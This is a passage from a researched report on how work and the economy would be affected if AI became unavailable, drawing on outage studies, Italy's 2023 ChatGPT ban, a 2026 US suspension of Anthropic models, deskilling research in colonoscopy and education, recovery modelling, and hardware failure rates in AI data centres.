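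If users did spread the failure, the withdrawal of one provider can become a wider outage within two hours. If they did not, the three companies either failed together by chance or shared a supplier that nobody has identified. It is also not known how much work people lost. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that downtime can quickly reduce firms' revenue and delay their decisions, but he gave no figure.

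### Stock trading when ChatGPT is down

Exchanges log every trade, so financial markets are one of the few places where losing access to AI for two hours leaves a detailed record. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, used those records to see what American investors did during ChatGPT outages. They found eight outages in trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours, as Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market*. Trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent relative to its average level.

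The fall appeared about half an hour into an outage, so investors were probably not using ChatGPT to place orders. It was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to read the news.

Lin compares the drop with a fall of 3 to 7 percent in stock turnover on the first full day of a power cut that affects 0.5 percent of American electricity customers. The ChatGPT outages affected users everywhere rather than a small fraction of them, so the comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is more important to traders than electricity.

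A 10 percent fall in trading volume doesn't mean a 10 percent loss of value, because some of the missed trades may happen later the same day. How well prices reflect the news is a better sign of harm. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* has evidence that fewer well-informed trades took place during outages, and *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* finds that prices took longer to absorb information. The second paper also contains a theoretical model in which chatbots improve markets until too many investors use them and make the same mistakes at the same time. Beyond that point, an outage could make prices more accurate, so the loss from a withdrawal can be negative.

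Cheng and colleagues found that trading fell more among professional investors than among the public when ChatGPT was down. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that suggests private investors depend on it too, since their trades followed ChatGPT's reading of the news except during outages. Both results could be right, because the first measures how much people trade and the second measures what they base their trades on. *Generative AI and Asset Management*, which also uses outages as a test, found that hedge funds earned more by using AI while other funds gained nothing significant. By Hirschman's reasoning, losing access would not have significantly reduced the other funds' returns.

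All of this is evidence of sensitivity. It shows that some professional work had come to depend on ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022, and that this dependence was visible within half an hour of losing access. It doesn't show what the same investors would have done by the following week.

### Four days without language models

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users in South Korea to stop using language models for four consecutive working days. They recruited eleven people and excluded one who broke the rules. Six of the remaining ten were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. Participants wrote in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use a model. They made 200 entries in total and gave interviews afterwards.

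Participants went back to search engines and found them laborious. Some avoided asking colleagues because they feared seeming lazy, though two who did ask found people more helpful than the models had been. Several accepted lower standards. One graduate student, who normally had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided the emails didn't need perfect English. Participants also misjudged how long tasks would take, and the English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. But people also understood their work better and felt that it was more their own.

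Some participants put their work off. The same graduate student said afterwards that she should start hers now that the study was over. Postponing work does little harm over four days, but it wouldn't help anyone cope with a year without AI. A researcher who measured only those four days would count the delay as either a total loss or no loss at all.

The sample probably leaves out the people with the most to lose. One undergraduate said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Anyone else who relied on it and had a fixed deadline also had good reason not to volunteer. A sample of ten is also too small to show how common any of these reactions is, and the researchers did not measure output. The study is most useful as a list of ways people adapt, which larger studies could measure: searching, asking someone,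 doing the task worse, doing it later, or not doing it.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded. The ban let economists compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who still had access. They studied programmers, many of whom work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and records every change to it.

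Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They calculated how much the Italians' activity changed between the four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and the four after, then subtracted the change in the other three countries over the same days. The difference estimates the effect of the ban, provided that nothing else affected activity in Italy alone.

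Italy's ban had no statistically significant overall effect on developers' output. Developers did something productive on about 23 percent of days, and the ban raised that by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the data fit anything from a 4 percent fall in this measure to a 9 percent rise. The one clear loss was that Italian developers became about a third less likely on a given day to close an "issue", a bug report or request that a user files against a project.

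Less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed, although the effect soon shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they could not recognise as wrong, and they cite research in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect. ChatGPT might also have distracted them. The study identifies beginners by the age of their GitHub accounts, so an experienced developer who opened an account in 2018 counts as a beginner.

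The same two economists had first reported a different result. In April 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* estimated that Italian developers' releases, the finished versions they publish for others to download, fell by around 50 percent for two working days and then fully recovered. Releases are rare, the drop appeared only among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of output in the same paper showed no significant change. The result is therefore not a clear example of high sensitivity and low vulnerability. The 2024 version replaced this estimate, using a larger sample and different measures.

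*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) then studied the whole ban and found a loss after all. It also found that developers took up new programming languages 8.4 percent less without ChatGPT.

| Study | Developers | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 in Italy, Austria and France | Up to three working days before the ban and five after | Releases down about 50% for two days, then normal |
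| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Code output down 6.4% |

The last two results conflict most sharply over beginners, who gained from the ban in one study and lost the most output in the other. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to time, because software projects go through design, coding, testing and feedback, and a loss might not show in the first four days. If they are right, losses in this kind of work don't follow the usual pattern of a large shock that fades as people adapt, and studies of brief outages will miss some of the damage. But the two studies also used different measures and comparison countries, and a sixteen-week window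 gives unrelated events in Italy more time to affect the result. The 6.4 percent figure is an average over the four weeks, so it alone can't show whether developers were recovering by the end.

Neither study measures a complete loss of AI. After the ban, Google searches jumped for virtual private networks, which let Italians appear to be in another country. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also jumped. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, which limited their effect. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working, and Kreitmeir and Raschky add that Italians could still reach Claude and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound. Bonabi and colleagues checked whether people had switched to other tools or evaded the ban, and concluded that neither affected their results much.

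ChatGPT was also only four months old, and GitHub's records do not show who used it. An average over all Italian developers therefore includes some who had never used it. If a quarter of them used ChatGPT for their code and only they were affected, an average fall of 6.4 percent would mean a fall of about 26 percent among users. This dilution may help explain why *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found generally smaller productivity effects in natural experiments than in controlled trials, where every member of one group has the tool.

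### Withdrawal by government order

In June 2026 a US government order cut off access to AI, as the Italian authority had done, but this time the system was more capable and the cutoff was worldwide. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to deny its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day.

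Customers lost little because the models were new and a substitute was available. Anthropic had released the models on 9 June, only three days before the withdrawal, so hardly anyone could have rebuilt their routine work around them. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. By Baldwin's definition of dependence, a typical customer's loss was the difference between Fable and the next best model for two and a half weeks. The case therefore shows low sensitivity, but a similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for two years would probably cause larger losses.

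The Strategist's *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), a commentary written for Australian readers, draws a harsher lesson from the episode, that access to such a system "does not degrade gradually; it fails discretely". This is accurate for Fable itself, but most customers fell back to a slightly older model, which is a form of gradual degradation. The commentary is more persuasive about what diversification can achieve. An Australian bank that buys from several American companies is protected against an order aimed at one of them, but not against one that covers them all. For customers outside the United States, an order covering every company would be close to a general withdrawal, even though every model was still running.

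Recovery time varied between users, and customers the government had approved regained access first. In the last week of June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while Fable's general users waited until July, as Bove (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. In a longer shortage, the order in which users regain access could matter as much as the size of the loss, as it did for the scarce inputs in Elliott and Jackson's model.

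A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department raises the possibility of a more lasting break. Earlier in 2026, Bove writes, the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. An organisation that leaves a supplier permanently can't just postpone work until service returns. It has to choose another model, test whether it does the same jobs reliably, rewrite the software that called the old one and retrain its staff. Those costs count as vulnerability, and they could be large even if the break caused little disruption on the first day. Anthropic would also lose, because it still relies heavily on federal contracts.

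### From these cases to a general withdrawal

During the Italian ban, the September outage and the June suspension, people who lost one model could switch to another. The South Korean volunteers gave up all AI models, but everyone around them still had AI, so work from others arrived at its usual speed. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' survey question, too, everyone around the respondent keeps AI.

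Most of those affected could also expect the service to return, and that affects what they do as well as how they feel. A firm that expects an outage to end by lunchtime has no reason to hire anyone or reorganise, and it can clear a three-hour backlog with some overtime. The losses from a week without AI may therefore be more or less than 56 times those from three hours. Backlogs eventually outgrow the overtime available, and some work, such as sorting urgent scans, is worthless when late, but people also start to adapt over a week. No case so far has lasted long enough, with heavy enough use, to show which effect is stronger.

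Another weakness of the oldest evidence is that Italian programmers in April 2023 had worked without ChatGPT as recently as the previous November and still remembered how. People who have since lost the skill, or never acquired it, would have less to fall back on. The way people use AI has also changed. In 2023 an outage interrupted a conversation, and the user could carry on from the last answer. Companies now give AI agents long tasks with several steps, and Advanced Television lists stalled coding jobs and broken connections to other software among the new kinds of failure. When an agent stops halfway through changing a bank's payment software, someone has to work out what it changed before anyone can continue or undo the work. The trading studies and the Italian data include no comparable failures.

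Some biases make the loss look too large. These withdrawals came without warning, and firms with a month's notice would presumably lose less. People may also learn to prepare if failures are frequent. Dai advises firms to arrange for several models, fallback procedures and continuity plans. Having several models is usually the easiest to arrange, since it takes only a second contract, but it helps only when access to a single provider is lost.

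## How long it would take to replace AI in critical work

Withdrawals of AI have been short so far, so estimates of recovery time have to come from models and from evidence about how well people still work without AI. Recovery time can matter more than how much is lost on the first day. A hospital that loses 5 percent of its output for a month loses a day and a half of work in total, compared with a fifth of a day if it loses 20 percent for one day.

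### Adding up the loss over time

Engineers who study blackouts, hurricanes and terrorist attacks add up such losses with the inoperability input-output model. Yacov Haimes, Joost Santos and others developed it in the early 2000s, and Lian and Haimes (2006), in *Managing the risk of terrorism to interdependent infrastructure systems*, set out a dynamic version that follows sectors as they recover. Inoperability is the share of its normal output that a sector fails to produce, so 0 means business as usual and 1 means that everything has stopped. Apart from a change of letters, the equation in Sellevåg (2021), *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences*, a study for Norwegian defence planners, is

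dq/dt = K(Dq + c − q)

Here q lists the inoperability of every sector, D holds the fraction of each sector's inoperability that passes to each of the others, c represents any fall in final demand, and K holds each sector's recovery rate. Suppose banks remain 20 percent inoperable. If the entry in D for the effect of banks on retailers is 0.3, retailers end up 6 percent inoperable. If the entry for the effect of retailers on hauliers is 0.5, hauliers end up 3 percent inoperable, even if they have no dealings with the banks.

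For a single sector with normal demand and no spread, the equation gives an exponential recovery, q(t) = q(0)·e^(−kt), and the total loss in days of normal output is q(0)/k. Suppose output falls by 20 percent and the shortfall shrinks to 1 percent, a factor of 20, in 30 days. Then k is ln(20)/30, or about 0.1 per day, and the total loss is 0.2/0.1, or 2 days of output. If the same recovery takes 365 days, the total loss is about 24 days of output, even though the initial drop is the same. A sector that lost only 5 percent at the start but recovered at this slower rate would lose about 6 days of output, three times as much as in the 30-day recovery.

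A reserve helps much less when recovery is slow. In *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, Barker and Santos extended the model to include stocks of finished goods, which let a firm keep delivering for a while after its production fails. For sectors that can't store their product, they counted back-up equipment instead, such as generators for electricity. The equivalent for AI might be a smaller model on a bank's own computers, with enough capacity to cover the shortfall for three days. The last column of the table shows how much that would save.

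| Time for the shortfall to fall from 20% to 1% | Total loss | Time until the shortfall is 5% | Loss avoided by a three-day reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 2.0 days of output | 14 days | 0.5 days |
| 365 days | 24.4 days of output | 169 days | 0.6 days |

The exponential curve makes some recoveries look faster than they are, because on that curve recovery starts at once and is fastest at the beginning. If a firm has to recruit people before anything improves, its output may stay 20 percent down for two months before it starts to recover. Those 60 days would add the equivalent of 12 days of normal output to the losses during the recovery itself.

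The way the model spreads losses between sectors is also a poor fit for AI. Analysts usually fill in D from national accounts, which show what each sector buys from the others. They treat a failure as a fall in demand, so the loss travels from a sector to its suppliers. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), which applies the method to power cuts, estimates these upstream losses. In an AI withdrawal, the larger worry is the customers who can't get a service, such as hospital patients who can't be scanned, rather than the suppliers who sell less. Elliott and Jackson's model suits that problem better because it passes shortages down to customers. Sellevåg adds that a large disruption can change the structure of the economy, so analysts often limit the initial fall in demand to 10 percent. The method is therefore least reliable for severe disruptions, the cases that interest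 people most.

Sellevåg describes an alternative that may suit AI better. Analysts ask the people who run each service how much of it would fail if a particular supplier stopped for various lengths of time. A bank's payments manager might say that none of the service would fail after an hour without AI, but half would fail after a week. National accounts can't supply those answers because they record what the bank paid for the AI service, not what would happen without it.

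### From noticing the failure to training new staff

The recovery rate k compresses several steps into one number, and the kind of withdrawal determines which of them are available.

| Step | Single-provider withdrawal | General withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the failure | Needed | Needed |
| Switching to another model | Usually the main remedy | Impossible |
| Returning to older software | A stopgap while the new model goes through tests | Possible if the firm has kept the software |
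| Reassigning staff | A stopgap | The main remedy in the first weeks |
| Rehiring and retraining | Rarely needed | Needed wherever existing staff cannot cover the work, with other employers hiring at the same time |

Noticing a failure takes minutes when a service returns an error message, but it can take far longer when a model keeps answering and its answers get worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a sepsis prediction model that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A hospital in that position doesn't know it has lost a service, so it can't begin the other steps in replacing it.

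The Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggests that switching AI providers takes longer than signing a second contract, because the replacement has to pass the same checks as the original. Returning to older software is quicker if it still runs and someone has kept its rules up to date. If a bank has screened payments with AI for three years without updating its old rules, those rules may miss newer kinds of fraud.

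Reassigning staff works only as long as there are enough of them. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women, AI cut the work of reading breast scans by 44 percent compared with the usual practice of having two radiologists read each scan. If a screening service had reduced its radiologists' hours to match and then lost the AI, its staff could do only 56 percent of the reading that the old practice required, and it would need almost 80 percent more hours to do all of it. It could instead have one radiologist read each scan, which would roughly halve the work and let the service keep up with new scans, but would probably miss some cancers. The number of scans read might recover within days, but the number of cancers found might not recover until the service had hired more radiologists, who take years to train.

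The steps can overlap, so recovery can take less time than the sum of the steps. The bank could advertise for payment clerks on the first morning while its engineers try another model. It probably won't, because it expects the service to return. If the service doesn't return, each week the bank waits before recruiting adds a week to the recovery.

### Whether skills last while AI does the work

Reassigned staff are useful only if they can still do the job. Most of the direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot growths. From then on, the clinics switched the AI on or off according to the date. The study compared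 examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After they began using it, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without it. This drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

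When the AI was on, the same clinics found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still below the rate before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse at the task and that the AI made up only part of the difference. But anything else that made adenomas rarer or harder to find that winter would have produced the same pattern. Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022 may have done so. It freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, and the doctors were busier.

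In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that a heavier workload could explain the fall in detection. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which can affect how much they find. Recovery time depends heavily on whether the doctors lost a skill or changed a habit. A doctor who has stopped looking carefully may only need a reminder, while one who no longer recognises a flat growth needs retraining.

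*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial closer to a withdrawal of AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors carried out 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
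|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of these seven doctors, all with below-average detection rates at the start, did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average. AI had made no detectable difference for the experienced doctors, so by Hirschman's reasoning they had nothing to lose when it was removed.

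Pedersen and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflict with the Polish result. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their work without it, so the harm may disappear once AI is removed. A Japanese study casts some doubt on this explanation. Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a hospital that had AI in half its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection without AI did not decline there, even though the hospital used both methods throughout. However, doctors' skills may also have changed over the three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

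The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a loss like the Polish one. Among the experienced doctors, its confidence interval is consistent with a detection rate of about 23 to 31 percent after removal, and 23 percent would be a fall of about five points. The trial also averaged results over several months, which could have hidden a drop in the first few weeks followed by a recovery. Someone planning for a withdrawal most needs to know about those weeks. Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are, and the Norwegian and Japanese results give further reason for caution.

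Colonoscopy is also a favourable case for keeping skills, since the doctor still holds the camera and examines the bowel with the AI on. Bank staff who no longer screen payments get no such practice, so they may be more like drivers who follow satellite navigation. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, cite research in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their own way. A three-year follow-up had similar results.

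### People who learned the job with AI

A long withdrawal of AI would also test people who had never done the work without it. Experiments on learning with AI have had mixed results. In a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school pupils practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher during practice, but after the researchers took it away, they scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

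Shen and Tamkin found a similar loss among adults in a 2026 experiment for Anthropic. They had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant. On a quiz they took afterwards without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent. People who had asked the AI to explain things tended to do better than those who had let it write the code.

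In other work, AI has helped people learn. Lira and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who practised writing job application letters with AI later wrote better letters unaided than people who had practised alone, despite putting in less effort. Reading a good AI-written example helped just as much. The less experienced Norwegian doctors, who had AI for part of their early careers, showed no lasting gain or loss. So learning with AI need not leave people unable to work without it. The harm appeared where AI gave learners answers they would otherwise have had to work out, and a busy office is likely to use it that way too. However, all these experiments with learners were short compared with a career, and a quiz on a new library is very different from running a bank's payment system.

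Memory research suggests that people who once had a skill can relearn it much faster than they first learned it. Margondai and colleagues accept this in a theoretical paper with no data of its own, but they worry that work in aviation or emergency medicine can't wait even for a short period of relearning. People who never had the skill would need the full training.

A firm's recovery time depends partly on how many of its staff did the job before AI. If a bank replaces 15 percent of its payment staff each year, and everyone it hires learns the job with AI, then after five years about 44 percent of the staff will have done the job without AI, and after ten years about 20 percent. The bank's recovery time could grow over those years even if its AI spending and daily output stayed the same.

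### What financial regulators already measure

Financial regulators have turned the same concern into rules. In Britain, banks must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which must include a length of time. This is the maximum disruption that customers, the firm and the financial system could tolerate. Since the end of March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within these limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

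An impact tolerance limits how long a disruption can last, which is different from the total loss in the inoperability model. Suppose a bank decides that its customers could tolerate a 5 percent shortfall in payments indefinitely, but a larger one for only two days. In the example above, the shortfall takes 14 days to fall to 5 percent in the fast recovery and 169 days in the slow one. The bank breaches its tolerance either way, even though the total loss is twelve times as large in the slow recovery. Nobody can recruit and train payment clerks in two days, so to stay within the limit the bank has to rely on a second model, old software or staff who can already do the work.

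The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, focuses more on suppliers. When an outside technology service supports a critical or important function, a financial firm must have and test an exit plan for moving the service to another supplier or bringing it in-house. Firms also keep a register that records how hard each such supplier would be to replace. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published indicators that authorities could use to monitor AI in finance. The indicators of dependence include how critical a service is, how few companies provide it and how easily firms could substitute another. The board found that authorities were still at an early stage of collecting such data.

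A bank with contracts for three companies' models would score well on measures of substitutability, even if it had no way to screen payments without AI. In principle, British impact tolerances handle a general withdrawal of AI better, because the limit applies whatever caused the disruption. But the bank still has to choose which scenarios to test, and it may not consider the loss of every AI model plausible. That judgment would be harder to defend after three AI companies had outages on the same morning in September 2026.

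### Testing a withdrawal

The Norwegian trial did remove AI from working medical care, so such tests are possible. But the clinics never depended on it in the way a bank might depend on AI to clear payments. The doctors could carry out every examination without it, they knew in advance that it would go, and the researchers measured how many polyps they found, not how long the clinics took to adjust. (The South Korean diary study also took AI away, but from volunteers who mostly had only their own work to worry about.)

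A test that withdraws an embedded AI service would need to protect the people who rely on it. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Screening 10,000 women without the AI could mean missing about 14 more cancers. A hospital could avoid most of that harm by leaving the AI running but hiding its results from staff, then checking them in time to treat any patients the staff had missed. Researchers would also learn which cases people had missed, and the hospital could bring the AI back at once if the queue became dangerous.

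Staff should know that a test is coming but not when, so that they can't clear their backlog or bring in extra people beforehand. To simulate a general withdrawal, the organisers would also have to block the AI built into office software and search engines, along with staff's own chatbot accounts. Otherwise staff would switch to another model, as many Italians could in 2023, and the test would measure the withdrawal of only one provider. Even a strict test in one hospital would probably understate the effects of a general withdrawal, because the hospital's suppliers and customers would still have AI.

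The test would measure how long after the AI stopped it took for someone to notice, for the fallback to produce its first usable result, and for output to return to a stated share of its former level, such as 95 percent. Researchers should count errors as well as output, since a payments team can maintain its pace by approving every payment without checking it. They should also record overtime and help from other departments, because a team that restores its output by working 14-hour days can't keep that up for a month. After the AI comes back, they should keep measuring until the backlog is cleared.

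Small tests can easily miss serious losses. Researchers would need about 1,250 examinations before the change and as many after it to have an 80 percent chance of noticing a fall in doctors' detection rate from 30 to 25 percent. The experienced Norwegian doctors carried out just over 1,000 in each phase. The length of the test matters as much as the number of examinations. A weekend exercise can show whether the night shift knows where the manual procedures are, but it takes weeks to find out whether staff get faster with practice or wear out. The hospital would also have to repeat the test every year or two, because the earlier result stops applying as staff who remember the old way of working leave.

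## What AI systems lose without power, chips and maintenance

In a disconnection, the AI side could lose computing capacity, running models and stored copies of models. Engineers can measure these losses of function whether or not an AI system has interests of its own. How long the losses last depends on whether power, chips or maintenance is missing, and on how much of the recovery needs people.

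### From seconds without power to years without new chips

A chip stops almost at once when its power fails. Data centres therefore usually have batteries that last for seconds or minutes while diesel generators start. The generators often have enough fuel for a day or two and need deliveries to run longer.

The backup supply has to power the cooling pumps and fans as well as the chips. If only the cooling fails, densely packed chips can heat up within minutes, slow down and then switch off to avoid damage. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its Llama 3 models, found that even midday heat slowed the chips enough to make training speed vary by 1 to 2 percent over the day.

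Losing the outside network links immediately cuts a model off from its users, although the model can keep running. Links inside the data centre matter most for training, the process that creates a model. Thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, work on the same model and exchange results at every step. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for this traffic, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each link failed only once in five years. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports a much lower failure rate for Alibaba's links, 0.057 percent a month, which would mean about two failures a day across 100,000 links.

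A lack of spare parts or new chips takes longer to matter, because a data centre loses capacity gradually as its machines fail.

| Missing input | When function falls | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | After minutes on batteries, or often a day or two on generators | People reconnect the supply and restart the servers |
| Cooling | Usually within minutes | Technicians repair pumps, chillers or the water supply |
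| Outside network links | At once for users | Engineers repair the links or reroute the traffic |
| Replacement parts | Gradually, over months | Suppliers deliver parts and technicians fit them |
| New chips | Over years, as old chips fail | Factories make chips and technicians install them |

Failures of shared systems are more likely to stop a whole computing system than failures of individual chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Delta had eight system-wide outages in that time. Three began in the network, two in the file system, two with maintenance, and one when a tornado disturbed the power supply. GPU errors were frequent, but none of them stopped the whole system.

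### Why an interruption is not a destroyed chip

Meta's Llama 3 report contains the best-known figures on hardware failure in AI. Over 54 days, a training job on up to 16,384 GPUs stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for software updates and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

Software bugs caused 12.9 percent of the 419 unexpected stops, and network switches or cables caused another 8.4 percent, so many of the stops didn't involve a dead chip. Even if each stop had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have been losing about 17 percent of its GPUs a year. The count is high because all the GPUs have to finish each step together, so one fault can halt the whole job. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the rest.

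Newer records allow a rough comparison. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) covers 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer GPUs, and *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of running 128 second-hand GPUs. The table converts their counts to a common rate, with eight GPUs to a server.

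| Cluster | GPUs | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.8 |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.3 |
| Lablup | 504 | 4.9 |
| Cao and colleagues | 128 | 9.9 |

These clusters counted failures differently, and Lablup's figure rests on only 17 failures. The fall between the two Meta jobs is more informative. It depended on maintenance, because it came partly from aggressively removing faulty GPUs. Newer chips are not always more reliable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 GPUs had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, possibly because H100s have more memory.

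Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 44 percent of the time for useful training. They raised that share to 80 percent by letting most of the cluster keep training while the affected part recovers. The hardware failed just as often, so the work lost to a failure depends heavily on the software.

The share of failures that need new hardware is harder to establish. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7 percent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, where it fixed 73 percent. The failures that a restart can't fix are not all broken chips, since a reset may clear some of them. Lablup lists seven GPU error codes from its cluster. Nvidia's instructions are to restart the program for three of them and to reset the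 GPU or reboot the server for the other four.

Cao and colleagues counted replaced parts directly. They cleared 50 of their 58 incidents with resets and fixed the other eight by replacing five ordinary processors, two network cards and only one GPU. They had stress-tested the used GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones, which probably reduced the number of GPU replacements. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta also separately tracks how often training fails and how often technicians swap hardware.

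A fault that needs only a reset can last a long time if nobody performs one. On Delta, a memory error persisted for 17 days during testing because no monitoring system triggered a reset. Another fault took 23 hours to clear, from when operators stopped sending new work to the server to when it finished rebooting.

### How fast capacity would shrink without repairs

Suppose power, cooling and software resets continue, but nobody replaces failed parts. If a fraction f of the working machines fails permanently each year, the share still working after t years is (1 − f)^t.

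Published failure rates vary widely. Cao and colleagues lost one GPU in 128 over a year, or 0.8 percent. The data scientist David Bader puts the usual figure at about 9 percent a year in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025). IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). The table treats IBM's figure as a share of servers and every failure as permanent, which is pessimistic because some failures may not have needed a new part.

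| Assumed rate of permanent failure | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of GPUs a year | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 9% of GPUs a year | 91% | 75% | 62% |
| 2% of servers a month | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| 5% of servers a month | 54% | 16% | 5% |

Part of the spread comes from counting GPUs in some cases and servers in others. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026), a paper on repairs at Google, reports that each machine has over 100 replaceable units and stops working when one of its components fails. If 9 percent of GPUs fail in a year and one dead GPU disables its server, only 47 percent of eight-GPU servers will still be intact at the end of the year. The second-hand cluster lost less than 1 percent of its GPUs, but its eight failed parts could have disabled up to half of its 16 servers if no one had replaced them.

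The formula also assumes that every machine is equally likely to fail, at a constant rate. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a training job. If a few bad machines cause most of the problems everywhere, losses would slow once those machines were gone. Ageing would have the opposite effect.

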